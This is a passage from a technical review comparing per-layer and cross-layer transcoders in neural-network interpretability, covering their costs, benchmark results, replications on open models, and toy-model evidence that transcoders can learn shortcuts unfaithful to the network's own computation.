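With 32 active units, a transcoder would use 49,152 parameters on a token and an MxD about 4.8 million, nearly 100 times as many. In a MOLT, which mixes transforms of different ranks, the average transform has as many parameters as about 83 latents. Higher-rank transforms are also active more often, so the average active transform is even larger. With the same number of active parameters, a transcoder could keep many more latents active, and its error would fall. The claimed thousandfold saving in computation therefore depends on treating a transform as no more complex than a latent.

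Larger units also lack an advantage of transcoders. A transcoder latent always writes in the same direction, so a researcher can read its connection to any later latent from the weights. But the direction in which an MxD expert writes depends on the whole hidden vector, and the direction in which a MOLT transform writes depends on its input. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intend MOLTs to be used with SAEs, which supply the latents that the transforms connect. They tried to use the weights alone to identify the pairs of SAE latents that each transform links most strongly, but found the results hard to interpret.

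Tracing single prompts worked better, and some transforms performed recognisable operations. Others mostly responded to common words such as "is", and some seemed redundant. For example, a latent for France activated a latent for Paris through a transform for France.

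## Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders compared

Each expert or transform computes more than a single latent does, but still belongs to one layer. A CLT latent is larger because it can also write to later layers. This makes a CLT far larger than a set of PLTs with the same number of latents, so a fair comparison has to determine whether the extra write vectors help enough to justify the added size.

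### Why write to later layers

Transformers often write the same information to the residual stream in several layers. One likely reason is that in many models the stream grows roughly exponentially with depth. Each layer rescales the stream to a standard size before reading it, so older information fades unless later layers write it again. If the stream grows by 20% per layer, a vector written in layer 1 has about 16% of its original share of the stream ten layers later. Ameisen and colleagues observed this growth in 18L, the 18-layer language model they used for most of their tests.

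PLTs need a separate latent in each layer that renews the same information. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the answer is "Denmark", the PLT attribution graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. In the CLT graph, latents in layer 1 replaced the whole path.

Long chains give researchers more nodes to interpret and are more likely to be incomplete. If each latent in a chain of six has a 90% chance of being in the dictionary, the whole chain is present only about half the time. When a latent is missing, its contribution comes from an error node, which has no inputs, so a researcher can't trace the path back any further.

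A CLT saves more when layers repeat each other more often. Among the CLT latents that Ameisen and colleagues trained, some write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between. The extra decoders do little for the first group.

A CLT also doesn't remove every kind of duplicate. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, because the CLT had split "say 'during'" into narrower latents for different contexts. Larger CLTs seemed to split such latents more finely. The researchers still had to group similar latents by hand before they could read a graph.

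Merging layers can hide steps that the original network takes. In the Copenhagen example, the PLT graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other, but the CLT graph left this out.

Writing to several layers also makes experiments on single latents harder. To test a PLT latent, a researcher can change what it adds to one MLP's output. If a CLT latent writes to layers 2 and 3, however, its effect in layer 3 may result from its effect in layer 2 in the original network, so changing both would count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs once, fixing them up to a chosen layer, and letting only the later layers respond. The result depends on which layer they choose.

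### Anthropic's comparison

Ameisen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million latents in total on 18L, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for 18L had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 active latents per token. The largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active latents per token.

The cross-layer transcoders for 18L were compared with a set of per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of latents, and with 18L's own neurons, with every activation below some threshold set to zero. The neurons were thresholded because their strong activations are easier to interpret than their weak ones.

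The replacement model built from the largest CLT gave the same most likely next token as 18L on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded easy tokens. Larger CLTs matched 18L more often, and CLTs matched it more often than PLTs with the same number of latents. CLTs also had lower reconstruction error than PLTs at a given sparsity and did better on two interpretability scores from LLM judges. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than the neurons.

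Changing from PLTs to CLTs also improved average graph scores over 260 prompts more than any other change in method. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the difference with individual graphs, each from transcoders with 10 million latents.

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Analogy between capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
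| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The CLT's shorter paths can explain why the replacement scores are far apart while the completeness scores are almost equal. As a rough check, suppose the completeness score is the fraction of each node's input along a path that comes from sources other than errors. A CLT path of 2.3 steps would then have a replacement score of $0.80^{2.3}\approx0.60$, and a PLT path of 3.7 steps would have one of $0.78^{3.7}\approx0.40$. Both are close to the reported values. With the CLT's path length, the PLT would score about 0.56.

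This calculation uses path lengths from a different prompt, so it is only suggestive. But it implies that the CLT's higher replacement score comes mostly from shorter paths, and only slightly from smaller errors at each node. Whether the shorter paths are an improvement depends on whether the original network's computation also takes so few steps.

CLTs and PLTs differed much less in the tests that came closest to measuring mechanistic faithfulness, and CLTs had no clear advantage. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed a latent, the CLT's response one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original network's, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest PLT replacement models the error built up slightly faster over several layers.

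They also checked whether the CLT's graphs predict the effect of deleting a latent. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second latent of deleting the first. Part of this agreement is nearly guaranteed, because with the attention patterns fixed, a change to one latent must affect the latents that read directly from it roughly as the graph predicts. Only the effects that pass through other latents along the way really test the graph.

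### Equal numbers of latents, unequal cost

For a network with $L$ layers, a set of PLTs has $L$ decoder matrices and a CLT has

$$L+(L-1)+\cdots+1=\frac{L(L+1)}{2},$$

because the latents in layer 1 write to all $L$ layers, those in layer 2 write to $L-1$, and so on. The CLT therefore has $(L+1)/2$ times as many decoder parameters for the same number of latents, and the ratio grows with depth. The table applies this to three CLTs that researchers have trained on open models. The parameter counts are calculated from the number of latents and the width of the residual stream (768, 2,048 and 4,096 numbers).

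| Model | Layers | Latents per layer | Decoder matrices, PLT | Decoder matrices, CLT | Decoder parameters, PLT | Decoder parameters, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 49,152 | 12 | 78 | 0.45 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 65,536 | 16 | 136 | 2.1 billion | 18 billion |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 32,768 | 36 | 666 | 4.8 billion | 89 billion |

The last of these CLTs has about eleven times as many decoder parameters as the language model has parameters in total. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders also need encoders, which are the same size in both designs, so the ratio between their total sizes is smaller than the ratio between their decoders. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the CLT is just under ten times as large as the per-layer transcoders in total.

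Training time rises in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, on one H100 GPU, a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train, and one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, PLTs with the same numbers of latents would take about 30 and 340 hours.

A comparison at equal numbers of latents therefore gives the CLT many more parameters. 18L has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT covers 17 layers and has about five times as many parameters as the PLTs. With the same training compute, each PLT could have had about five times as many latents.

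Ameisen and colleagues also compared the designs at fixed training compute. CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others, because they needed far fewer latents to reach a given level of performance. They conclude that CLTs are at least as effective as PLTs for a given amount of compute, and probably more so. They add that PLTs, and even graphs made from raw neurons, can also give interesting results. The case for CLTs is more modest here than at equal numbers of latents, and it comes from a group with the hardware and software to train large CLTs efficiently.

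Besides more computation, CLTs need more communication between GPUs. In Anthropic's set-up, the latents are divided among many GPUs, which add up their partial predictions at every step. A CLT predicts every layer's output at once, so for a network with L layers, each GPU exchanges L times as much data as it would for a per-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs might be made more efficient by learning a single linear map from each layer to each later one and sharing it among all latents. Each latent would then need only one write vector of its own.

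Most of the arithmetic in a CLT's decoder is wasted, because nearly all latents are zero on any token. Sparse decoding looks up only the write vectors of the active latents, scales them and adds them together. This is faster only when few latents are active, since looking up scattered vectors is slower per vector than one large matrix multiplication. Sparse decoding helps CLTs more than PLTs, because a much larger share of a CLT's parameters is in its decoders.

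### Replications on open models

Other groups have since trained CLTs on open-weight models. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, which replicates and extends circuit tracing, on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and attribution graphs. Lin (2025) announced it in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, which also links to open CLTs and the code for training them.

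Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* used the GPT-2 small CLT in the table, which has 589,824 latents across 12 layers. Goodfire trained it on 100 million tokens of web text and used ReLU instead of JumpReLU for simplicity. The mechanism makes GPT-2 small complete a range of years with a later year, and Dunefsky and colleagues had already studied it with a PLT.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained the Llama-3.2-1B CLT with *CLT-Forge*, their software library for training CLTs and exploring their graphs. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU hours. The library saves time by storing the network's activations on disk in advance. For this run, they would have taken up about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced that to about 4 terabytes. Part of this reduction comes from rounding each number to eight bits, which introduces an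 error of 12.5% in the stored activations, about as large as the whole reconstruction error of Anthropic's best CLT on 18L.

On GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs explain 70 to 80% of the variance, with replacement scores around 0.8 and completeness scores around 0.95. Both graph scores are higher than in Anthropic's example above, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't show that these CLTs are better. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score and found the results unstable and noisy.

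The CLT-Forge paper describes several other libraries for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). EleutherAI's library trains TopK CLTs and computes activations during training, which avoids storing them but repeats the work whenever a token is reused. Another library, by Tigges, divides latents among GPUs and allows a choice of activation functions. Two more suit models about the size of GPT-2. CLT-Forge starts with ordinary matrix multiplication and switches to sparse decoding once few enough latents are active. In tests with a residual stream width of 2,048, the two methods broke even at about 20 active latents when the dictionary was 8 times as wide as the stream, and at about 100 when it was 32 times as wide.

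Researchers studying a behaviour rather than comparing methods often use PLTs. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used them on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in what they call the largest study of its kind on open models. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct next word is "an" because "accountant" comes after it. In the graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, latents for "accountant" fed into latents for saying "a" or "an".

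To check the graphs, Hanna and Ameisen set the latents for the planned word to zero in examples a model got right, and the probability of "an" fell. They multiplied the same latents by five in examples a model got wrong, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Multiplying random active latents didn't help. When "a" was the right answer, neither change had much effect, probably because "a" is the usual choice and needs no planning. The study doesn't compare PLTs with CLTs, but it shows that PLT graphs are good enough for finding a mechanism and predicting the effect of changing it. Like the users of CLTs, Hanna and Ameisen had to group similar latents by hand.

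### One budget for all layers

The compute a CLT needs also depends on how many latents it activates and in which layers. Some layers are harder to reconstruct than others, so the Cross-Layer TopK method of Zhuo and colleagues fixes the total number of active latents for each token but lets the number in each layer vary.

On each token, the method gives latent $i$ in layer $l$ the score

$$s_i^l=\max(z_i^l,0)\,\Bigl\lVert\bigl[w_i^{l\to l};\,w_i^{l\to l+1};\dots;w_i^{l\to L}\bigr]\Bigr\rVert_2,$$

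where $z_i^l$ is its activation before selection and the $w$'s are its write vectors, joined end to end. The score is the length of everything the latent would write, in all layers together. For example, a latent with an activation of 2 and two write vectors of lengths 3 and 4 scores $2\times\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=10$. A latent in the last layer with an activation of 3 and one write vector of length 3 scores 9, so the first latent takes precedence even though its activation is lower. The method keeps the highest scores among all 1.18 million latents.

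Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, each with 32,768 latents per layer and a target of 360 active per token. Fixed TopK in the table is a CLT that keeps ten latents active in every layer. The comparison includes no PLTs.

| CLT | Active latents | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
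| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, in use | 289 | 29.04% | not given | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Fixed TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how they share out the 360 latents. Cross-Layer TopK lowers FVU by 0.57 percentage points. Across versions trained with different budgets, Zhuo and colleagues found that FVU falls as the budget to the power −0.13. By that rule, sharing the budget across layers lowers FVU about as much as using 17% more active latents would. This is a small but useful gain for a change that requires nothing extra, though Zhuo and colleagues don't report how much FVU varies between training runs.

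The gap to JumpReLU is much larger, but it is weaker evidence about the choice of activation function, because 41.2% of the JumpReLU latents were dead, meaning that they hadn't been active in roughly the last 8.2 million tokens of training. The JumpReLU CLT also used a different sparsity penalty from Anthropic's. That penalty was sensitive to its settings, so a better-tuned version might have come closer.

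Under fixed TopK, with ten latents in every layer, FVU was about 5 to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK gave 12 to 14 latents to most of layers 10 to 22, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, and gradually fewer to the last layers, down to 0.9 in layer 36. In layers 5 to 27, the number of latents a layer received correlated at 0.85 with its FVU under fixed TopK. JumpReLU's split was similar but more uneven, ranging from 1.4 to 28.5 latents per layer.

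The early layers didn't follow this pattern. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents although it was easy to reconstruct. An early latent can reduce the error in more layers than a late one, while still counting as only one latent toward the limit. The scoring rule may also favor early latents. A latent in layer 1 has 36 write vectors and a latent in layer 36 has one, so if all the vectors have the same length, the early latent scores six times as high for the same activation.

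FVU fell in the first 27 layers, most in layer 1, by 2.0 points, and by 1.3 to 1.6 points in the difficult layers 15 to 19. But the last nine layers all became less accurate, with FVU rising by up to 2.2 points in layer 35. These layers can be approximated with few latents of their own because earlier latents also write to them. Even when active latents are split equally across layers, an average of 185 contribute to each MLP's output in this CLT, compared with ten in PLTs with ten active latents per layer.

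Cross-Layer TopK also had the best graph scores, averaged over 100 prompts, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its better reconstruction. JumpReLU came second for replacement despite having the worst FVU, which they attribute to its larger number of active latents.

Neither explanation accounts for the BatchTopK version, which had a higher FVU and fewer active latents than fixed TopK but the same replacement score. Shorter paths could explain all three results. Every design that can move latents between layers moved them away from the last layers, so a path has fewer late latents to pass through. The small differences in completeness are also consistent with shorter paths. Path lengths would help decide between these explanations, but Zhuo and colleagues don't report them.

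Because the total is fixed at exactly 360 active latents per token, training can also use sparse decoding from the start, without monitoring the count. On 128 GPUs, sparse decoding and a better division of the decoder among the GPUs together cut the time for a training step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a speed-up of 2.9 times. The better division alone gave a speed-up of 1.9 times with ordinary matrix multiplication.

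Even a faster CLT is still very large. A set of PLTs with the same number of parameters as this CLT could have nearly ten times as many latents per layer. Zhuo and colleagues found that FVU scales as the number of latents to the power −0.16. If PLTs followed the same rule, and if it held well beyond the sizes tested, ten times as many latents would cut their FVU by about 30%. It is unknown whether that would be enough to match the CLT.

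### A comparison on vision transformers

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs directly by training both on the 12-layer image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The encoder divides a picture into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a class token to summarise the whole picture. CLIP classifies the picture by comparing the final class token with a text description of each category.

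PLTs and CLTs had the same number of latents and the same TopK rule, which kept 128 latents active per token in each layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs with each kind of transcoder and let the errors build up from layer to layer. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP classified correctly when all 12 MLPs were replaced, either for the class token alone or for every token.

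| Dataset | Original | PLT, class token | CLT, class token | PLT, all tokens | CLT, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.40 | 61.74 | 53.89 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 | 39.54 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.46 | 80.86 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only the class token, both designs kept almost all of the accuracy, and CLTs led by at most 0.4 points. Replacing every token lowered accuracy for both, and PLTs did better on all three datasets, by 2.8 points on CIFAR-100. CLTs led again, by up to a point, when all tokens were replaced in only the last five layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the two designs behave very similarly.

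This result is disappointing for CLTs, since the CLT had 6.5 times as many decoder parameters but no consistent advantage. A possible reason is that cross-layer writing had little to add for patch tokens. Chatzoudis and colleagues measured how much each layer's latents contributed to the CLT's prediction for every later layer, using a version of CLIP with smaller patches. For patch tokens, most of the prediction came from the layer's own latents. Class-token predictions drew on many earlier layers, and CLTs also did slightly better on the class token. Cross-layer writing may also make accumulated errors worse, because an early latent with the wrong activation passes its error directly to every layer it writes to.

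The study measures classification accuracy and doesn't test whether CLTs give simpler graphs, which was the main reason for building them. The result also may not hold for language models, where the same information may persist through more layers.

Chatzoudis and colleagues still prefer CLTs, because only a CLT splits its prediction into contributions from each earlier layer. To test whether these contributions matter, they replaced only the last MLP with the CLT's prediction and removed parts of it. On ImageNet-100, removing the largest contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four largest left it at 80.6%. On CIFAR-100, the same two changes had similar effects, lowering accuracy from 61.3% to 59.7% and 60.0% respectively. These experiments test how the CLT builds its prediction. The original MLP reads only the stream at its own layer, so a large contribution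 from layer 3 doesn't mean that this MLP used anything directly from layer 3.

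## Transcoders that reproduce the output by different steps

A transcoder can match a layer's output without computing it as the layer does, just as two programs can sort the same list by different steps. This is less of a risk for SAEs, because an SAE only describes what an activation contains. If its latents are understandable and rebuild the activation, the description is valid. A transcoder also describes how the layer turns its input into its output, and a low error on ordinary text doesn't show that this description is right. If the transcoder uses a different method, it may fail on unfamiliar inputs, and its attribution graphs will show steps that the network never takes.

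### A memorised input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which a PLT does this. The work is an informal note from Anthropic, and Olah asks readers to treat it as preliminary. The network in the example replaces each number in its input with its absolute value, which takes two ReLU neurons per number:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

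In the training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data with a sparsity penalty learned almost exactly the network's own neurons.

Olah then repeated one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, so that it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an additional latent, which contributes

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b).$$

This latent recognises $p$ and writes $p$, so the transcoder has memorised $p$. The network hasn't, and handles $p$ one number at a time like any other input. Real language models do memorise some text, so a latent of this kind could be correct in a transcoder for one of them.

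The transcoder memorised $p$ because this reduced the number of active latents. The original network uses three active neurons for $p$, while the new latent can handle it alone. The transcoder's ordinary latents for the first three numbers must then stay inactive on $p$, and Olah found that their read directions had rotated to make this happen. For instance, a latent that reads $x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3$ is inactive on $p$ but still active when $x_1$ appears alone. Memorisation depended on the product of how often $p$ was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was, so both were needed.

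Reconstruction error on $p$ can't reveal the problem. With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the latent's activation on $p$ is $3-2=1$, and it writes exactly the right output. But if the first number falls to 0.9, the network's output becomes $(0.9,1,1)$ in the first three places, while the latent writes $(0.9,0.9,0.9)$. The Jacobians of the network and the latent for these three numbers show the difference:

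$$J_{\text{network}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{latent}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Their cosine similarity is only 0.58, although the two outputs on $p$ are identical.

### Training on slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy is to add the difference between the Jacobians to the training loss. Computing the full matrices for every input would be very expensive, so the method multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and compares the results. On average this gives the same penalty:

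$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}-J_{\mathrm{TC}}\rVert_F^2=K\,\mathbb{E}_v\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v-J_{\mathrm{TC}}v\rVert_2^2,$$

where the left side is the sum of the squared differences between entries and $K$ is a constant. In the toy model, this removed the memorising latent. The ordinary latents for the three repeated numbers remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder can partly avoid the new penalty. Olah observed latents with large weights and very negative biases, which had steep slopes but were barely active. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x-99.99)$ has a slope of 100 at $x=1$ but an activation of only 0.01, so an L1 penalty on it is very small. A penalty closer to a plain count of active latents penalizes such latents more.

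Even when a transcoder doesn't cheat, a perfect match to the network's Jacobian may not be desirable. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other features. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones for the other features those neurons represent. A transcoder that copied all ten directions would reproduce the interference along with the feature.

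Sparse transcoders couldn't match the whole Jacobian anyway, because their own Jacobian has rank at most the number of active latents. Lindsey and colleagues offer this as the reason MOLTs did better on this measure. Open transcoders for larger models also match the Jacobian imperfectly, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in late layers these transcoders did worse than the models' own neurons.

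It is harder to say whether the lookup tables that transcoders learn for addition are unfaithful in the same sense. The multi-laboratory review on Neuronpedia cites evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Transcoders miss this, which the review attributes to training that rewards them for preserving information but not the geometry in which the network holds it. A graph covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model gets the answer to 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Olah distinguishes descriptions that are wrong from those that are needlessly complicated. A lookup table for addition may be only needlessly complicated, since Lindsey and colleagues concede that it is accurate in some sense.

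### Two steps that a cross-layer transcoder turned into one

A PLT must produce each layer's output in a single step from that layer's input, which limits how far it can diverge from the network. A CLT can diverge further because its early latents can write directly to a later layer's output, regardless of what the layers in between do.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this on a network small enough to check by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Every input is 1 or −1. The network has two MLP layers and no attention, and the researchers chose the weights of its five neurons themselves. The first layer has four:

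$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\qquad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\qquad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one, which gives the answer:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Either $e$ or $f$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 when $a$ and $b$ are equal. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The sum $e+f+g+h$ is therefore 2 only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, and subtracting 1 then gives $i=1$. The table shows one true and one false case.

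| $a,b,c,d$ | $e$ | $f$ | $g$ | $h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (true) |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (false) |

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer and a JumpReLU activation. It reconstructed both layers perfectly with about two active latents per input. Only eight latents were ever active, all in the first layer. Four of them correspond to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write the correct values for both layers at once. The other four each detect a case in which one of the pairs is equal, and cancel the corresponding outputs. Together, the eight latents work as a lookup table from the inputs to the answer.

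A PLT trained on the same network also made no errors, but it kept both steps. Its second-layer latents read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and were active only when the answer was true, like neuron $i$.

The CLT's description leads to a wrong prediction. Suppose a researcher deletes $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from the residual stream in the true case above. Neuron $i$ then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1)=0$, and the network's answer changes to false. In the CLT, nothing connects these four values to the answer, so its graph predicts that deleting them will not change the answer.

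Readers who commented on the experiment questioned how much this matters. One pointed out that a single MLP layer could compute the whole function, so a CLT that needs only one layer might be good enough. The researchers answered that this network uses two steps, and that people train CLTs to learn how a network reaches its answer. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1. For example, with $a=3$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, $e$ is 3 and so $i$ is 2, even though $c$ and $d$ are equal. A lookup table learned from the 16 ordinary inputs would reproduce this only by chance.

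The researchers liked the test but not the definition behind it. Repeated addition and long multiplication give the same product for every pair of whole numbers, but they are different methods. The disagreement matters little for this network, because the CLT wrongly predicts the effect of deleting the intermediate values, and someone might well want to rely on such a prediction.

The experiment shows that a CLT can omit a step without losing accuracy, but not that omitting the step made the CLT sparser. The PLT the researchers analysed also had about two active latents per input, and an average of only 1.25 of the network's own neurons are active per input (three on each of the four true inputs, one on each of eight others, and none on the remaining four). The claim that sparsity favours such shortcuts in general depends on a separate argument about how heavily writing to additional layers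 is penalised.

### Why extra writes are cheap

In a TopK CLT, a latent counts as one active latent however many layers it writes to, so once it is active, further writes are free. JumpReLU CLTs do charge for them, but not much. Ameisen and colleagues use the sparsity penalty

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\bigl(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}\rVert\,a^\ell_i\bigr),$$

where $W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ is all of the latent's write vectors joined end to end. If a latent writes to $n$ layers with vectors of equal length $r$, the joined vector has length

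$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2+\cdots+r^2}=r\sqrt n.$$

Separate latents, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of $rn$. The tanh function widens the gap further because it never exceeds 1, so a latent whose penalty is already near the maximum can write more with almost no increase in penalty. The table gives the penalties for $\lambda=1$, with $c$, $r$ and the activation chosen so that the input to tanh is 1 for a single write.

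| Equal writes | Joined length, one latent | Total length, separate latents | Penalty, one latent | Penalty, separate latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 1.00 | 6.85 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 1.00 | 12.19 |

This discount makes CLTs useful when a network repeats the same information over many layers. It applies equally when later layers compute something new, as long as an early latent can predict the result from its own layer's input. The penalty has no term for whether the network took an intermediate step.

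Replacing a deep computation with a shallow one usually takes many more latents. For an AND of ten XORs, the hand-built design would need 21 neurons, but a table with one latent for every true input would need 1,024. Lange and colleagues accept this in principle, but argue that a CLT needs active latents in its first layer anyway, and that having these write to later layers adds almost nothing to the penalty. Inactive latents also add nothing to the penalty in the formula above, so a large table isn't penalized for its unused entries. Dictionary size still limits the table, and the researchers accept that lookup tables may be unworkable in real language models. A CLT might therefore take shortcuts mainly for common inputs, as Olah's transcoder did for $p$.

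The usual graph scores won't reveal a shortcut, because shorter paths tend to raise the replacement score. In the GPT-2 experiments on Neuronpedia, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs with roughly the same number of parameters. The higher scores could come from better latents, missing steps, or both.

### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

If writing to extra layers adds little sparsity penalty, CLTs should have more active latents in early layers, where each latent can write to more layers. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by training a JumpReLU CLT with about 10,000 latents per layer on 100 million tokens of web text, aiming for 12 to 15 active latents per layer. The first layer had many more active latents than the others, often over three times as many, and the last layers had especially few.

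The first layer's activations might need more latents. To test this, the researchers trained PLTs under the same conditions, with one loss summed over all layers as in the CLT. The PLTs' active latents were spread fairly evenly across layers. This is a good control because the two runs differed mainly in whether latents could write to later layers.

It shows that cross-layer writing moves activity towards the first layer, but it doesn't show that the CLT skips steps, because a latent that correctly represents information the network renews in every layer would cause the same shift. The pattern is also less extreme on Qwen3-8B-Base, where the Cross-Layer TopK and JumpReLU CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues both had the most active latents in layer 16.

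The second test used attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, built from an openly released CLT and from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope PLTs. The prompts included memorised passages, sentences written for the test, and random text from the internet. For each graph, Lange and colleagues added up the contributions of the latents in each layer. The running total grew about linearly with depth in the PLT graphs, while nearly all of the total came from the first two layers in the CLT graphs.

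Part of this contrast comes from the way CLT graphs are drawn. An edge from a CLT latent combines the effects of everything the latent writes, in every layer. If a first-layer latent writes to layer 20 and that affects the output, the effect appears in the graph as coming from the first layer. The Gemma transcoders also came from different developers, so they may differ in more than their architecture.

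### What the model does with a software licence

Lange and colleagues also studied a prediction for which the two kinds of graph support different explanations. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT licence, a short text attached to much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty.

The PLT graph contains two important groups of latents in late layers. One promotes every form of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit" or "build". The word that both groups promote is "sell". On this account, the model uses general knowledge of grammar even for a memorised text, and relies on memory only for what it can't work out from grammar.

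The CLT graph also has a latent for forms of "sell", but no counterpart to the verb-list group. Most of its connections lead straight back to latents in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active on almost everything. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had memorized the passage.

The verb-list latents respond to more than this licence. They were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Applying them at a strength of −0.7 changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model couldn't have memorised.

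These tests show that the verb-list latents respond to something general and can change the output. They don't establish that the model relied on this information to complete the real licence. A commenter objected that the CLT might just have missed one latent here, and the researchers replied that they expected CLTs to miss intermediate latents. That reply is reasonable, but one example can't show that such omissions are common, and the researchers said they were working on more. They also acknowledge that the CLT could be right and the PLT could show an intermediate step that the model doesn't take. They don't know why CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest inputs for a lookup table.

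Sometimes the model itself uses a shortcut. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2-2B activates latents for Texas and then latents for saying "Austin". The graph on Neuronpedia also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin. A graph with only the direct paths would be incomplete, but one without them might also be wrong. In the XOR network, the researchers knew the right answer because they had set the weights. Nobody knows the right answer for Gemma, so the evidence from language models remains indirect. The paper's summary on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still calls that evidence preliminary.

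### Changing the penalty or the reach of latents

Lange and colleagues suggest several remedies but had not systematically tested any of them. They think the most promising is to replace the length of the joined write vector with the sum of the lengths of the separate writes, so that $n$ equal writes count $n$ times as much as one.

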